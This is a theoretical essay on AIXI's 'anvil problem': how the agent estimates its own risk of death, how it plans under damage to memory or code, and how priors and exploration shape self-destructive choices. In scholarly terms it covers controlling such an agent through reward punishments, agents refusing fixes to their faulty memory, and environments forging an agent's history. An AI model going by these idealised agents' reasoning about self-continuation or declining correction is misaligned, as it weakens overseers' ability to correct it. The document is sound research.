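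In the example with a constant 10% danger, the probability of surviving t cycles is 0.9^t, which shrinks to zero, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. If the theorem means that AIXI's estimate goes to zero with probability 1, it is false here, because the history is certain to end. If it means only that the exceptions among endless histories have probability 0, it is trivially true, because all the endless histories together have probability 0. In that sense, it would be equally true that the estimate goes to 1/2 with probability 1.

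The proof has the same weakness. It averages the squared differences over μ, which gives the histories that reach cycle t a total probability of only 0.9^(t−1). If only one percept is possible, each squared difference is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The sum would be finite even if ξ never learned anything.

Now suppose the chance of dying in cycle t is 1/(t + 1)², so the danger shrinks over time. An agent that reaches cycle 1, 2 or 3 survives it with probability 3/4, 8/9 or 15/16, respectively. The probability of surviving all of the first t cycles is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which approaches 1/2. Half of all agents in this environment therefore live for ever, and the theorem applies to them. Their estimates of the danger go to zero, except in cases with a total probability of 0. The true danger also goes to zero, so these estimates are correct in the limit.

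This holds beyond the example. Whenever endless histories have a positive probability, the dangers along almost all of them must add up to a finite total, by a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, and so must shrink to zero. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death goes to zero regardless of the true probability. But when read with P, their theorem is vacuous unless the true probability goes to zero too.

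A small change makes the theorem informative under a constant danger. One step of the proof already replaces the average over μ with an average over its twin, μ_norm, under which every history is endless. AIXI's estimate therefore goes to zero with μ_norm-probability 1, which describes an agent that always survives. The second theorem needs no change because it applies to each survival separately. An agent facing the 10% danger has a 12% chance of surviving 20 cycles, and if it does, it will underestimate the danger as the table shows.

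The chance of dying in the next cycle can approach zero even when death is certain to come eventually. For example, if the chance of dying in cycle t is 1/(t + 1), the probability of surviving the first t cycles is also 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero. But if AIXI keeps surviving, it does come to believe that it will live for ever. In the two-hypothesis example, the agent's probability of living for ever is the weight of the safe hypothesis, which rises from 50% to 89% after 20 survivals. For AIXI following a fixed policy, Lévy's zero–one law implies that this probability approaches 1 with μ_norm-probability 1.

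### Whether the inference is a mistake

Suppose 2,000 agents hold the two hypotheses from the table, with half of them in a risky world and half in a safe one. After 20 cycles, all 1,000 agents in the safe world are alive, along with about 122 in the risky world. Every survivor thinks it has an 11% chance of being in the risky world, and about 11% of them are. Each puts its chance of dying in the next cycle at 1.1%, which adds up to about 12 expected deaths among all survivors. This matches the actual expected number, which is 10% of the 122 agents in the risky world. Those 122 greatly underestimate their risk, but the survivors' estimates are correct on average.

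Some writers on catastrophic risk would object that survivors should not count their own survival as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, argue that the long survival of life on Earth doesn't show that cosmic catastrophes are rare, because any observer would find that life had survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers.

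An agent could follow this advice by treating its survival as given and comparing hypotheses only by how well they predicted which percepts arrived. The relative probabilities of the risky hypothesis and its twin would then never change. After 20 cycles, the agent would still put its chance of dying in the next cycle at 5%, and the 1,122 survivors would together expect 56 deaths instead of 12.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the advice. He argues that what one should believe depends on the evidence one has, not on whether one could have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations and wants to estimate the chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and Jill, who lives on Mars and knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history. A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's. Jill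 can plainly count the long absence of fatal eruptions as evidence that they are rare. Thomas concludes that Jack, who has the same evidence about eruptions, should reach the same estimate.

Thomas finds the disputed step in a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. In their first calculation, humans' survival for about 200,000 years was a million times more likely at an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million per year than at 7 in 100,000. They then corrected the calculation by taking it as given that humans had survived long enough to become observers. If humans became observers only recently, the corrected calculation supports every rate equally. Thomas replies that surviving long enough to become observers is itself evidence of a low rate, and that including it restores the original result.

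Philosophers have had the same argument about a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could not have observed his own death, but it seems reasonable for him to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) defends such inferences against Elliott Sober's objection, which it traces to a confusion about what an agent should treat as background information.

Drawing conclusions from survival is easier for AIXI than for humanity. Thomas admits that part of his argument is controversial, because a catastrophe changes how many observers there will ever be, and philosophers disagree about how to reason about probabilities in such cases. AIXI is a single agent whose weights are fixed before its first cycle, so, like the prisoner, it can compare its survival with a probability it assigned beforehand.

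An agent also makes better choices if it learns from its survival. Suppose that one of two doors is safe and the other kills with probability 0.1 at each use, and the agent initially considers either door equally likely to be the safe one. After 20 safe trips through the left door, it estimates the risk of death per use at 1.1% for the left door and 8.9% for the right, so it keeps using the left. An agent that ignored its survival would estimate the risk at 5% for both and might switch doors for a trivial reward.

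AIXI's starting weights are harder to defend. Jack knows how often an eruption is fatal, but AIXI must learn this, and its class includes worlds in which something always saves it. Suppose the program for such a world is 20 bits longer than the program for the true, risky one, so that it starts with about a millionth of the weight. With a 10% risk of death per cycle, the agent would need to survive about 132 cycles before the two worlds had equal weight, and its chance of lasting that long is about one in a million. For any pattern of dangers, the chance that the agent ever survives long enough to offset a difference of b bits is at most 2^(−b). If the program for the world without endings is only two or three bits longer, though, lucky survival will mislead many more agents.

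In Thomas's volcano example, Jack and AIXI could reach different conclusions. Suppose eruptions have come once in every eleven generations, and Jack knows each has a 90% chance of being fatal. He estimates the risk to the next generation at about 8%, however long life has lasted. AIXI would also consider a world in which eruptions are just as common but never kill. Each eruption it survives favours that world by ten to one, so six offset a 20-bit disadvantage in prior weight. A person who had survived six such eruptions might also begin to doubt the 90% figure.

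## What the fixed boundary still rules out

Premises 2 and 3 of the anvil argument fail because AIXI's hypotheses can include an ending. Premise 4 is that AIXI plans as if the same undamaged policy will choose all of its future actions, which is why Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a dualist. Allowing for an ending doesn't refute this premise, because semimeasures give probabilities for percepts and the premise is about where the actions come from.

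### Three kinds of damage

Suppose AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot that sorts parcels for a reward. An anvil could crush the computer, so no further percepts arrive. It could cut the cable to the robot's arm but leave the camera and the reward signal working. Or it could damage the computer's memory or processor, so the robot keeps sorting, but badly.

AIXI can represent the first case by semimeasure loss. For the second, its class contains hypotheses under which the percepts after the blow don't depend on the actions:

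ν(e | h a) = ν(e | h a′) for all actions a and a′, and every history h after the blow

If an idle arm yields no reward, every later action is worth 0, including the best one. AIXI still plans as if its intact policy were choosing, but this does no harm because the choices make no difference.

V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's post, described programs of this kind. After a certain action, the program ignores everything AIXI sends and hands control to a subroutine called AGENT. AIXI could then work out that damaging AGENT will reduce its own reward.

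A program like V_V's can also imitate the third case. AGENT might sort parcels well if no anvil has fallen and misplace half of them otherwise, which would give AIXI the right value for dropping the anvil. But this description is false. The real arm still obeys the computer after the blow, but the computer sends different commands. No chronological semimeasure can describe this change in commands, because it takes each action as given and assigns probabilities only to the percept that follows.

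| Effect of the anvil | What a hypothesis can express | Value of the plan under that hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Percepts stop | Missing probability after the blow | Correct |
| Outputs no longer matter | Percepts that don't depend on the action | Correct |
| Computation or memory changes | The same percepts, but from a world that ignores or garbles intact commands | Correct only under such a substitute |

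For the third kind of damage, an accurate hypothesis about the world gives the wrong value. Even AIμ, which knows the true environment, would expect the robot to sort perfectly after the blow.

### A magnet next to the memory

A small example shows the size of the error. An agent acts for three cycles. In the first, a lamp lights up red or green with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent can open a box for a reward of 0.1 or leave it shut for no reward. In the third, it presses a red or a green button and receives a reward of 1 if the button matches the lamp. Opening the box exposes the agent's memory to a magnet, which replaces the stored colour with one picked at random.

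AIμ knows exactly how the lamp, the box and the buttons work. Once it has seen the lamp, it calculates:

opening the box: 0.1 + 1 = 1.1

leaving it shut: 0 + 1 = 1

AIμ opens the box. The recursion evaluates the third cycle at the actual history and picks the best button for it. But the agent in the third cycle reads the colour from a damaged memory, so it presses the right button only half the time. Opening the box is actually worth 0.1 + 1/2 = 0.6, which costs AIμ 0.4 of reward on average. All three percepts are certain to arrive, so semimeasure loss can't correct this error.

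AIXI might do better than AIμ, because it can adopt a false hypothesis. Suppose it plays the game many times, with a magnet that affects only the colour of the current round. In about half of the rounds in which it opens the box, its memory shows a red lamp, a red button and no reward, or the same with green. The true rule for the buttons makes these combinations impossible, so AIXI discards that rule the first time one appears. A natural replacement is the hypothesis that opening the box makes the winning button random. Under this hypothesis, opening the box is worth 0.6, so AIXI leaves it shut.

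This works only if the damage leaves a trace. Bensinger considered letting AIXI tamper with its recent memories and punishing it for doing so, but remarked that this won't teach it much if it forgets that it tampered. Suppose the magnet also rewrites the second cycle, so that the memory always shows a shut box. AIXI's failures then appear in rounds where it seems to have left the box alone. It might conclude that the buttons give rewards at random whether or not it opens the box. If it started out expecting 0.1 from the box, it still has no reason to leave it shut, and it could go on getting 0.6 a round instead of the 1 it could have had.

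### Why AIXI can't find itself among its hypotheses

AIXI's hypothesis class can't include a hypothesis in which the world contains AIXI's computer and determines what that computer does next, so adding one can't repair this.

A program that represents a hypothesis in the class may raise its estimate of a percept's probability as it runs, but may never lower it. To predict a screen that displays AIXI's next action, a program has to estimate the values of AIXI's actions and find the highest. If "left" is ahead and the program gives it a probability of 0.9, it can't lower that probability when "right" overtakes it. It can't wait for the final answer either, because it has no way to determine when the answer is final. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers, so Wyeth and Hutter treat the history of its actions and percepts as the product of a process outside the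 class.

AIXItl, the computable variant, has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle, but as Bensinger notes, its own computation takes roughly t · 2^l steps. With l = 20, that is about a million times as many steps as it allows any hypothesis.

The class does contain approximations of AIXI, and V_V expected the AGENT subroutines to be such approximations. Any machine that people could build would also run an approximation, so the missing exact copy may not matter much. Bensinger's deeper complaint is that AIXI can consider every way the physical world might be, including worlds with a robot that behaves just as it does, but cannot represent that it is that robot.

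The commenter dankane answered with a story in which AIXI notices a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own, and infers that its outputs affect the world only through BRAIN. Bensinger replied that AIXI would still treat BRAIN as a tool, and that people take more care with an object they believe to be themselves than with a useful toy. Dankane thought AIXI would have enough reason to be careful, since it would expect to lose its influence on its percepts if BRAIN were destroyed. This argument seems right for destruction, and it requires no concept of a self. Subtle changes to BRAIN are harder to handle, because AIXI has to guess how they would garble its commands.

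Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI, found a way to include the agent in its own class. They added programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult the same oracle. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but add that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Enlarging the class also doesn't remove premise 4. Opening the box is still worth 1.1 as long as the value formula uses the best action in every later cycle.

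### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct repair. AIXI predicts only percepts. Their variant, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 ..., as if one set of rules had produced both. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

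In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, including the action it is considering. For example, an agent might give two hypotheses equal weight. Under the first, it drops anvils with probability 0.9 and they are harmless, while under the second, it drops them with probability 0.1 and they end its percepts. Ordinary AIXI would assign probability 1/2 to the anvil being dangerous. Joint AIXI first updates as if it had dropped the anvil, which raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9 and lowers the probability of danger to 1/10. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

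Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a simple world where each percept is a single reward bit that copies the agent's latest action. Ordinary AIXI gives this world some fixed weight, so the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts never falls below that weight. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero. On those sequences, joint AIXI never settles into predicting the next copy with near certainty.

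Normalising the mixture fixes this. The probability of the correct next percept then approaches 1 in every deterministic environment whose percepts don't stop, whatever the actions. Normalisation preserves the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong percepts, so the wrong one must already have had almost no probability, and the missing probability was semimeasure loss. If we read that loss as a chance of death, joint AIXI can infinitely often assign a sizeable probability to its percepts being about to stop, in a world where they never do. Normalisation makes premise 3 true, as it does for ordinary AIXI.

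These results don't show how joint AIXI would behave in practice. The troublesome sequences can't be computed, and Wyeth and Hutter chose them to be as bad as possible. Joint AIXI might never act that way. It is an open question whether it learns to behave well when it picks its own actions, and whether it can learn in environments that involve chance, where Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation will help.

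Joint AIXI also keeps premise 4. It might predict that its actions after opening the box will be wrong half the time, but its plan still has it taking the best action in every later cycle. It would open the box for an expected 1.1.

Another variant, Self-AIXI, does use such predictions. It keeps a separate mixture of hypotheses about its own policy and plans only one step ahead, choosing the best next action given what it predicts it will do afterwards. If it has learned that it presses the wrong button half the time after opening the box, it values opening at 0.6 and leaves the box shut. But it treats its beliefs about its policy and about the environment as independent, so when it watches an anvil ruin another robot's judgement, it learns about the environment but not about its own policy. Wyeth and Hutter mention that one could combine joint AIXI's beliefs with Self-AIXI's way of planning,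 which would let the agent learn about its own policy from such evidence, but they don't work this out.

### AIXItl inside a game

The boundary can reduce an agent's reward even without any damage. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, showed this with AIXItl in a toy world that contains the computers its robots run on.

In Soares's five-step Precommitment game, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega inspects Rob's computer and gives up its cargo only if the first eight registers, or memory cells, hold a short program that will clearly drop Rob's cargo on the next step. A simple fixed program can pass the inspection and collect the $100, but AIXItl running on Rob's computer never can, however often the game is repeated. AIXItl's actions go to a single output register, while Omega inspects the registers that hold AIXItl's code. Soares argues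 that AIXItl fails because its code is also an output, which it doesn't control.

His second game needs no inspection. Rob and Omega earn 2 points each if they cooperate. Rob can exploit Omega and earn 3, but finding out how takes so much computation that Rob's machine heats up. Omega detects the heat and defects, which leaves both with 1 point. AIXItl goes through an enormous number of programs before every action, so its machine heats up even when it intends to cooperate.

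Connecting AIXItl's outputs to its code would let it rewrite itself, but Soares objected that the result would no longer be AIXItl. The modified agent would start out knowing nothing about how its code works and would probably replace itself with something useless. One reader suggested running each program that AIXItl writes and then restoring AIXItl from a backup. That could win the first game, but AIXItl would depend on a backup it doesn't know it has.

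Both games depend on how AIXItl computes, while the anvil argument is about whether it can keep computing. Soares connected the two when he wrote that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from interfering with its code, because it assumes it will act like AIXItl regardless. But the magnet example suggests that AIXItl might well pay after a few rays had struck and bad rewards had followed, though for the wrong reason.

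### Agents that the environment stores or computes

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed parts of the boundary between agent and environment in a series of papers. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers agents modelled on AIXI whose code the environment can read and rewrite. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* leaves the code intact but has the environment store the agent's memory. In each cycle, the environment gives the agent a complete history, which may be forged, and the agent plans as if it were true.

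The agent can detect a change to its recorded history only by recalculating what its policy would have done at each point and comparing that with the recorded actions. This check fails in the magnet example because the agent would have opened the box whichever colour it had seen. Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can also evade the check indefinitely. The environment lets the agent act for a while, deletes the second half of that stretch, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. The policy could have produced each shortened history, so the agent never detects the deletions.

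A reliable clock would expose the deletions. But Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment could still deceive a reward-seeking agent like AIXI infinitely often. In some environments such an agent stops exploring and becomes predictable, so a forger can write histories that match its habits. They think an agent built to seek knowledge could be fooled only finitely often, because nobody can consistently predict its actions.

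They also prove that an environment that can change an agent's memory can defeat every deterministic agent. In their example, the environment gives the agent the same memory in the second and third cycles. From the third cycle on, it gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's action differs from its action in the second cycle, and after every failure it restores that same memory. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it never gets a reward. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin gets an average reward of 1/2 per cycle. AIXI is deterministic, so no amount of computing power would help it here.

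An agent could instead be designed to account for the possibility that its memory is false. It would then have to estimate how likely each environment is to have produced its present memory, without knowing what it did before or even how many cycles have passed. Orseau and Ring propose a formula for this but suspect that no perfect, canonical answer exists.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* goes further and puts the code in the environment as well. In each cycle the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy that the agent will actually have. Without discounting, the value of the current policy π is

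V(π) = Σ_a π(a) Σ_π′ ρ(π′ | h a) · [ u + V(π′) ]

where a is the agent's output, π′ is the policy that the environment returns, ρ is the probability of that return given the history h and the output, and u is the utility gained in the cycle. (The full notation also makes V depend on the history.)

AIXI's formula maximises over actions in every later cycle, while this one does so in none. After the magnet, π′ is a policy with a random colour in its memory, so V(π′) is 1/2 and opening the box has the correct value of 0.6. The formula maximises only over the first policy, before the interaction begins. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who write that policy exercise genuine choice.

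In this model the policy still runs on a separate machine with unlimited computing power. The last step is to let the environment compute the agent too, making it part of the world. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may have to learn about its surroundings to dodge these patterns. The agent's value therefore takes into account that it can die, be damaged or be improved.

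Putting the agent's code inside the environment leaves a theory that gives little guidance. No reward-seeking agent can then do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment, because some environment gives that agent's code no reward and any other code a reward of 1 per cycle. Orseau and Ring admit that they lack insight into ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

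Self-reference adds a further difficulty. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. Fallenstein and Soares use a model based on formal logic to show that some naive designs reason incorrectly and can put off an important task for ever. These agents can procrastinate because of how they reason about their successors, whereas Hutter's agent with the button did so because of how it added up rewards.

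### The boundary as an idealisation

Hutter's defence, as Wyeth reported it in a comment on Bensinger's post, is that the anvil problem won't matter in practice. An AIXI with a camera sees its own hand holding the pen and reads what it writes. It will look for patterns in these percepts as in any others, and so form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

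The magnet's damage falls under that exception. Wyeth has proposed a way to cover some of it. Suppose engineers use an electrode to make the robot press green after AIXI has chosen red. If the history records green, AIXI learns only that green brought no reward. Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and recalculates, from the percepts alone, what AIXI would have chosen in each earlier cycle. It finds that it chose red and that red failed while the electrode was on. It can then learn that electrodes interfere with its commands, just as it could learn that a sticky button does. Wyeth proved that under any such interference this version does exactly as well as AIXI would in a world that garbled its commands in the same way.

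The theorem covers interference with an action after AIXI has computed it. It assumes that the record of percepts is true and the calculation is sound. The magnet falsifies the record, so the recalculation would start from the wrong colour.

The idealisation therefore works well for a robot that suffers small, reversible faults and remembers them. It also works for an anvil that destroys the machine outright, since AIXI can represent that as an ending or as a loss of control. It is least reliable for unprecedented damage that leaves the agent still acting, and for damage that the agent forgets.

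Improvements are a harder test for AIXI than damage. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI can't predict, even in principle, that people will update its code. Its plan already assumes the best possible action in every later cycle, so a better processor or memory adds no value to the plan. Suppose the agent in the lamp game has a faulty memory from the start, which always replaces the colour with a random one, and that in the second cycle it can give up 0.1 reward to have the true colour restored. Restoring the colour is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and refusing is worth 1/2, but AIμ values refusing at 1, so it keeps the faulty memory.

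## Whether AIXI would drop the anvil

Premise 5 is the prediction that AIXI will drop the anvil for a small gain, because the danger of death cannot deter it. AIXI as Hutter defined it always gives some probability to its own end, so the prediction depends on how large that probability is. AIXI might underestimate the danger because it hasn't yet learned about anvils, or it might be certain that there is no danger, in which case no evidence could correct it. Bensinger argued that AIXI is certain, and several of his critics replied that it just hasn't learned about the danger yet.

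### A choice that nobody can take back

Hutter gave a simple case of fatal ignorance, which he called HeavenHell. There are two possible worlds, μ_0 and μ_1, and two actions, 0 and 1. The first action alone determines all the rewards. In μ_1, an agent whose first action is 1 receives a reward of 1 in every cycle, while an agent whose first action is 0 never receives any reward. In μ_0, these outcomes are reversed.

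Over a lifetime of m cycles, AIμ collects a total reward of m in either world, because it knows which one it is in. An agent that must act without knowing this will get 0 in one of the two worlds, whichever action it picks. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it averages only m/2 in each world.

Hutter used the example to show that no agent can come close to AIμ's total reward in every environment. He then considered a more lenient standard, which counts an agent's wrong decisions instead of the reward it loses. An agent in hell has made only one wrong decision, because every later action is as good as any other. Hutter thought we shouldn't blame somebody too much for a single mistake made with too little information.

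The commenter V_V defended AIXI in the same way, writing that the anvil is a problem for any agent that learns by trial and error in a non-ergodic environment, whether or not the agent can represent itself. An environment is ergodic if an agent can reach any state from any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that much of the research on learning from rewards assumes ergodicity and so avoids the problem. One of three anonymous AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's posts agreed with V_V, saying that any learner, including a human, might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is bad.

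This is a good defence of an inexperienced AIXI, but Bensinger had already excused mistakes that come from inexperience. In his story, AIXI is an accomplished scientist by the time it picks up the anvil. In HeavenHell, the agent must choose before it can learn anything.

Suppose the agent first sees some hints, each with a 90% chance of pointing to the right action. Each correct hint multiplies the odds of the true world by nine. An agent that starts out thinking the wrong world is 1,000 times as likely will still choose hell after three correct hints, because the odds are then 1,000 to 729 against the true world. After four, it will choose heaven. But an agent that gives the true world zero probability will choose hell no matter how many hints it sees.

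Like the agent with odds of 1,000 to 1, AIXI can learn to avoid the anvil if it gets enough of the right evidence, because its hypothesis class contains worlds in which the anvil is deadly.

### How much risk AIXI will accept

Suppose that leaving the anvil alone brings AIXI a reward of 0.5 in every cycle forever. Dropping it ends the percepts with probability p, and otherwise brings a reward of 1 in every cycle forever. If the discount weights add up to 1, the two actions are worth

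leaving the anvil: 0.5

dropping the anvil: p · 0 + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p

AIXI drops the anvil only if p, its estimated probability of death, is below 1/2. At p = 0.4, it drops the anvil. This is reckless by human standards, but AIXI has taken the risk of death into account. Any agent that maximizes expected reward would take the same gamble on the same estimate.

The threshold depends on the reward AIXI expects if it survives. If that reward is g in every cycle, AIXI drops the anvil when (1 − p) · g is greater than 0.5.

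| Reward per cycle after surviving the anvil | AIXI drops the anvil if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.51 | 2% |
| 0.5 or less | It has no reason to drop it |

The exchange of actions and percepts is the same in every row, so the protocol alone doesn't determine what AIXI does. Even if AIXI were certain of surviving, it would drop the anvil only if it expected something better after the blow than before it. In the earlier example, where dropping the anvil raised only a single reward, a risk of about 1 in 5,000 was enough to stop AIXI.

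AIXI might also take a risk to find something out. Bensinger imagines that it suspects there is a big heap of reward at the bottom of a cliff and jumps off to check. Let q be the probability of the heap, which would pay 1 in every cycle, and p the probability that the jump is deadly. Otherwise AIXI lands safely, gets nothing in that cycle, and goes back to earning 0.5. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.99, the jump is worth

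q + (1 − p − q) · 0.99 · 0.5

and AIXI jumps if this is more than 0.5. If it is certain that the jump isn't deadly, a probability of about 1% for the heap is enough. If it gives death a probability of 10%, the heap needs a probability of almost 11%. For an agent that discounts very little, the heap has to be more likely than death. Curiosity is therefore cheap for an agent that is certain of its safety and expensive for one that is merely unsure.

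### Learning about a death that hasn't happened

AIXI can't learn by experiment that an anvil would kill it, because it wouldn't survive to observe the result. It would have to infer this from other evidence, and Bensinger and his critics disagreed about whether it could.

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia suggests that the programmers punish AIXI with low rewards whenever it gets close to danger. Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI what the programmers think is deadly. If AIXI faces an exotic threat that it expects them to miss, it won't expect a punishment and so won't care about it. He also objects that small, brief punishments don't teach AIXI to fear an endless run of zeros. When Xia proposes making the punishments steadily larger, Bensinger replies that the expected punishment might need to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn.

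If rewards can't go below 0, it would be hard for the programmers to penalize AIXI as much as dying would. An AIXI that earns 0.5 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left would lose 500 by dying. To impose the same loss, the programmers would have to withhold its reward for all 1,000 cycles, which would leave AIXI no time to use the lesson.

But AIXI will leave the anvil alone if the expected punishment for dropping it outweighs the expected gain, even if that punishment is milder than death. If dropping the anvil would bring an extra 0.1, losing a single reward of 0.5 is enough to deter AIXI. Bensinger's larger figure applies when AIXI suspects that dropping the anvil would bring a huge reward.

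A later commenter argued that AIXI would generalise from mild pain. If a heat sensor lowers the reward a little more with each step towards a fire, the simplest prediction is that the next step will lower it further. A program that predicts a pot of gold in the flames has to be longer. Hutter made the related point that a malfunctioning robot does its task less well and receives less reward, so it learns to maintain itself.

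Learning from injury works for dangers that hurt AIXI before they kill it. A robot that has dented its arm with a hammer has some evidence about what an anvil would do, but a robot whose battery runs flat without warning had no evidence of that danger. AIXI could also draw the wrong lesson from its injuries, since it has survived all of them and each survival makes it more confident that it will survive the next.

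The anonymous specialist compared training AIXI to raising a child. Adults give very bad rewards for dangerous experiments and can later teach the child to do some dangerous things safely. He thought AIXI might be easier to raise than a teenager because it explores no more than is strictly rational. However, he expected that keeping it under control for long periods could be very hard in practice.

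Nobody alive has experienced death, but Bensinger thought that people learn about it by seeing others die and concluding that the same could happen to them. V_V replied that people are born with a concept of being dead and assume that it brings little reward, so they only have to learn what causes it. AIXI starts without this concept, and its percepts continue when it watches an anvil crush a machine just like its own.

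AIXI can still learn a lot about anvils by watching. Suppose it has seen anvils silence 50 robots of the same make as its own, and that two programs predict everything it has seen. In one, anvils silence every robot of that make, while the other makes an exception for the robot that supplies AIXI's percepts. Seeing anvils silence another 50 robots won't help AIXI choose between the programs, because both predict it.

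As with the two physics simulations described earlier, the choice then depends on which program is shorter. In the example where AIXI drops the anvil if p is below 1/2, a one-bit difference is enough: AIXI leaves the anvil alone if the program with the exception is one bit longer, which makes p 2/3, and drops it if that program is one bit shorter, which makes p 1/3.

AIXI can rule out some of the programs that favour survival. If it covers its camera and the picture goes black, it learns that its percepts depend on the hardware. If its motor fails and its rewards fall, it learns that its actions do too. Xia uses the motor example to argue that AIXI would want to keep its body intact. Bensinger answers that AIXI might expect to still affect the world after its body is gone, perhaps by lifting things telepathically. AIXI's past would neither contradict nor support this, and a program with telepathy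 has to specify how the telepathy works.

Designers could also give AIXI some of this knowledge at the start. V_V thought that an agent acting alone in the real world would need something like the inborn human knowledge that cutting off a finger is bad. Hutter lists what animals rely on, including reflexes, innate behaviour, an internal reward tied to the state of their organs, and a protected childhood. He also suggests putting extra knowledge, z, into AIXI's first percept. His bound on AIXI's total prediction error then falls from about ln 2 · K(μ) to about ln 2 · K(μ | z), where K(μ | z) is the length of the shortest program for the true environment when z is available. If that program is a million bits long without z but only 100 bits long with it, the bound falls from about 693,000 to 69.

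The bound covers only AIXI's predictions about the actions it takes. An AIXI with an excellent manual will soon predict its ordinary experience very well, but the bound doesn't guarantee that AIXI will believe what the manual says about anvils, because it has never tested that part.

### A universal machine for every policy

Program lengths and p both depend on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can determine almost everything AIXI does, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the numbers of actions and percepts are finite.

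Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy π, any ordinary universal mixture ξ, and a small number ε. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. They then mix the two:

ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + ε/2 · ξ

Because ξ′ contains ξ, it still gives some weight to every hypothesis in AIXI's class, and some universal machine produces ξ′. After rescaling, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε). While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so these weights never change.

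If AIXI departs from π, it gets no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth the same as it would be under ξ. AIXI therefore departs only if it expects very little reward from following π, ε or less.

If π never touches an anvil, AIXI never touches one, even if anvils are safe and profitable under ξ. But π could instead drop an anvil in cycle 500. Suppose that ξ assigns the drop a 99% chance of death and a 1% chance of a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Dropping the anvil is then worth 0.01. With ε = 0.001, leaving it alone is worth less than 0.001, so AIXI drops it.

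This AIXI expects the anvil to kill it but drops it anyway, because it expects a worse outcome if it doesn't. The anvil argument correctly predicts this act but mistakenly attributes it to a belief in immortality. Seeing AIXI destroy itself therefore wouldn't show that it held that belief.

With a finite lifetime, the result holds for every policy, because for any policy some universal mixture makes its actions the only optimal ones. Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles. The universal machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. Every scrambling is equally likely, so the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of its percepts. All policies then have the same value, and whether AIXI drops the anvil depends on how it breaks ties.

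No known criterion for a natural universal machine excludes all the bad machines, though one could object that nobody would choose them. The indifference prior needs a machine with no programs of m bits or fewer, and a different machine for each lifetime. Leike and Hutter themselves call the choices "unlucky or adversarial".

In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of errors, because the predictor sees the right answer each time, whatever it predicted. But AIXI never sees what would have followed from the actions it avoided, so it may never correct a bad prior. Premise 5 is therefore true for some universal machines and false for others, which makes it false as a claim about AIXI in general.

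### Agents that must try everything

AIXI may not explore enough to correct a bad prior. Adding exploration would help, but Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explores enough to learn every environment will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself.

An agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense if, with probability 1 in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value available from its present position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard, because it only has to do as well as any agent could in that trap.

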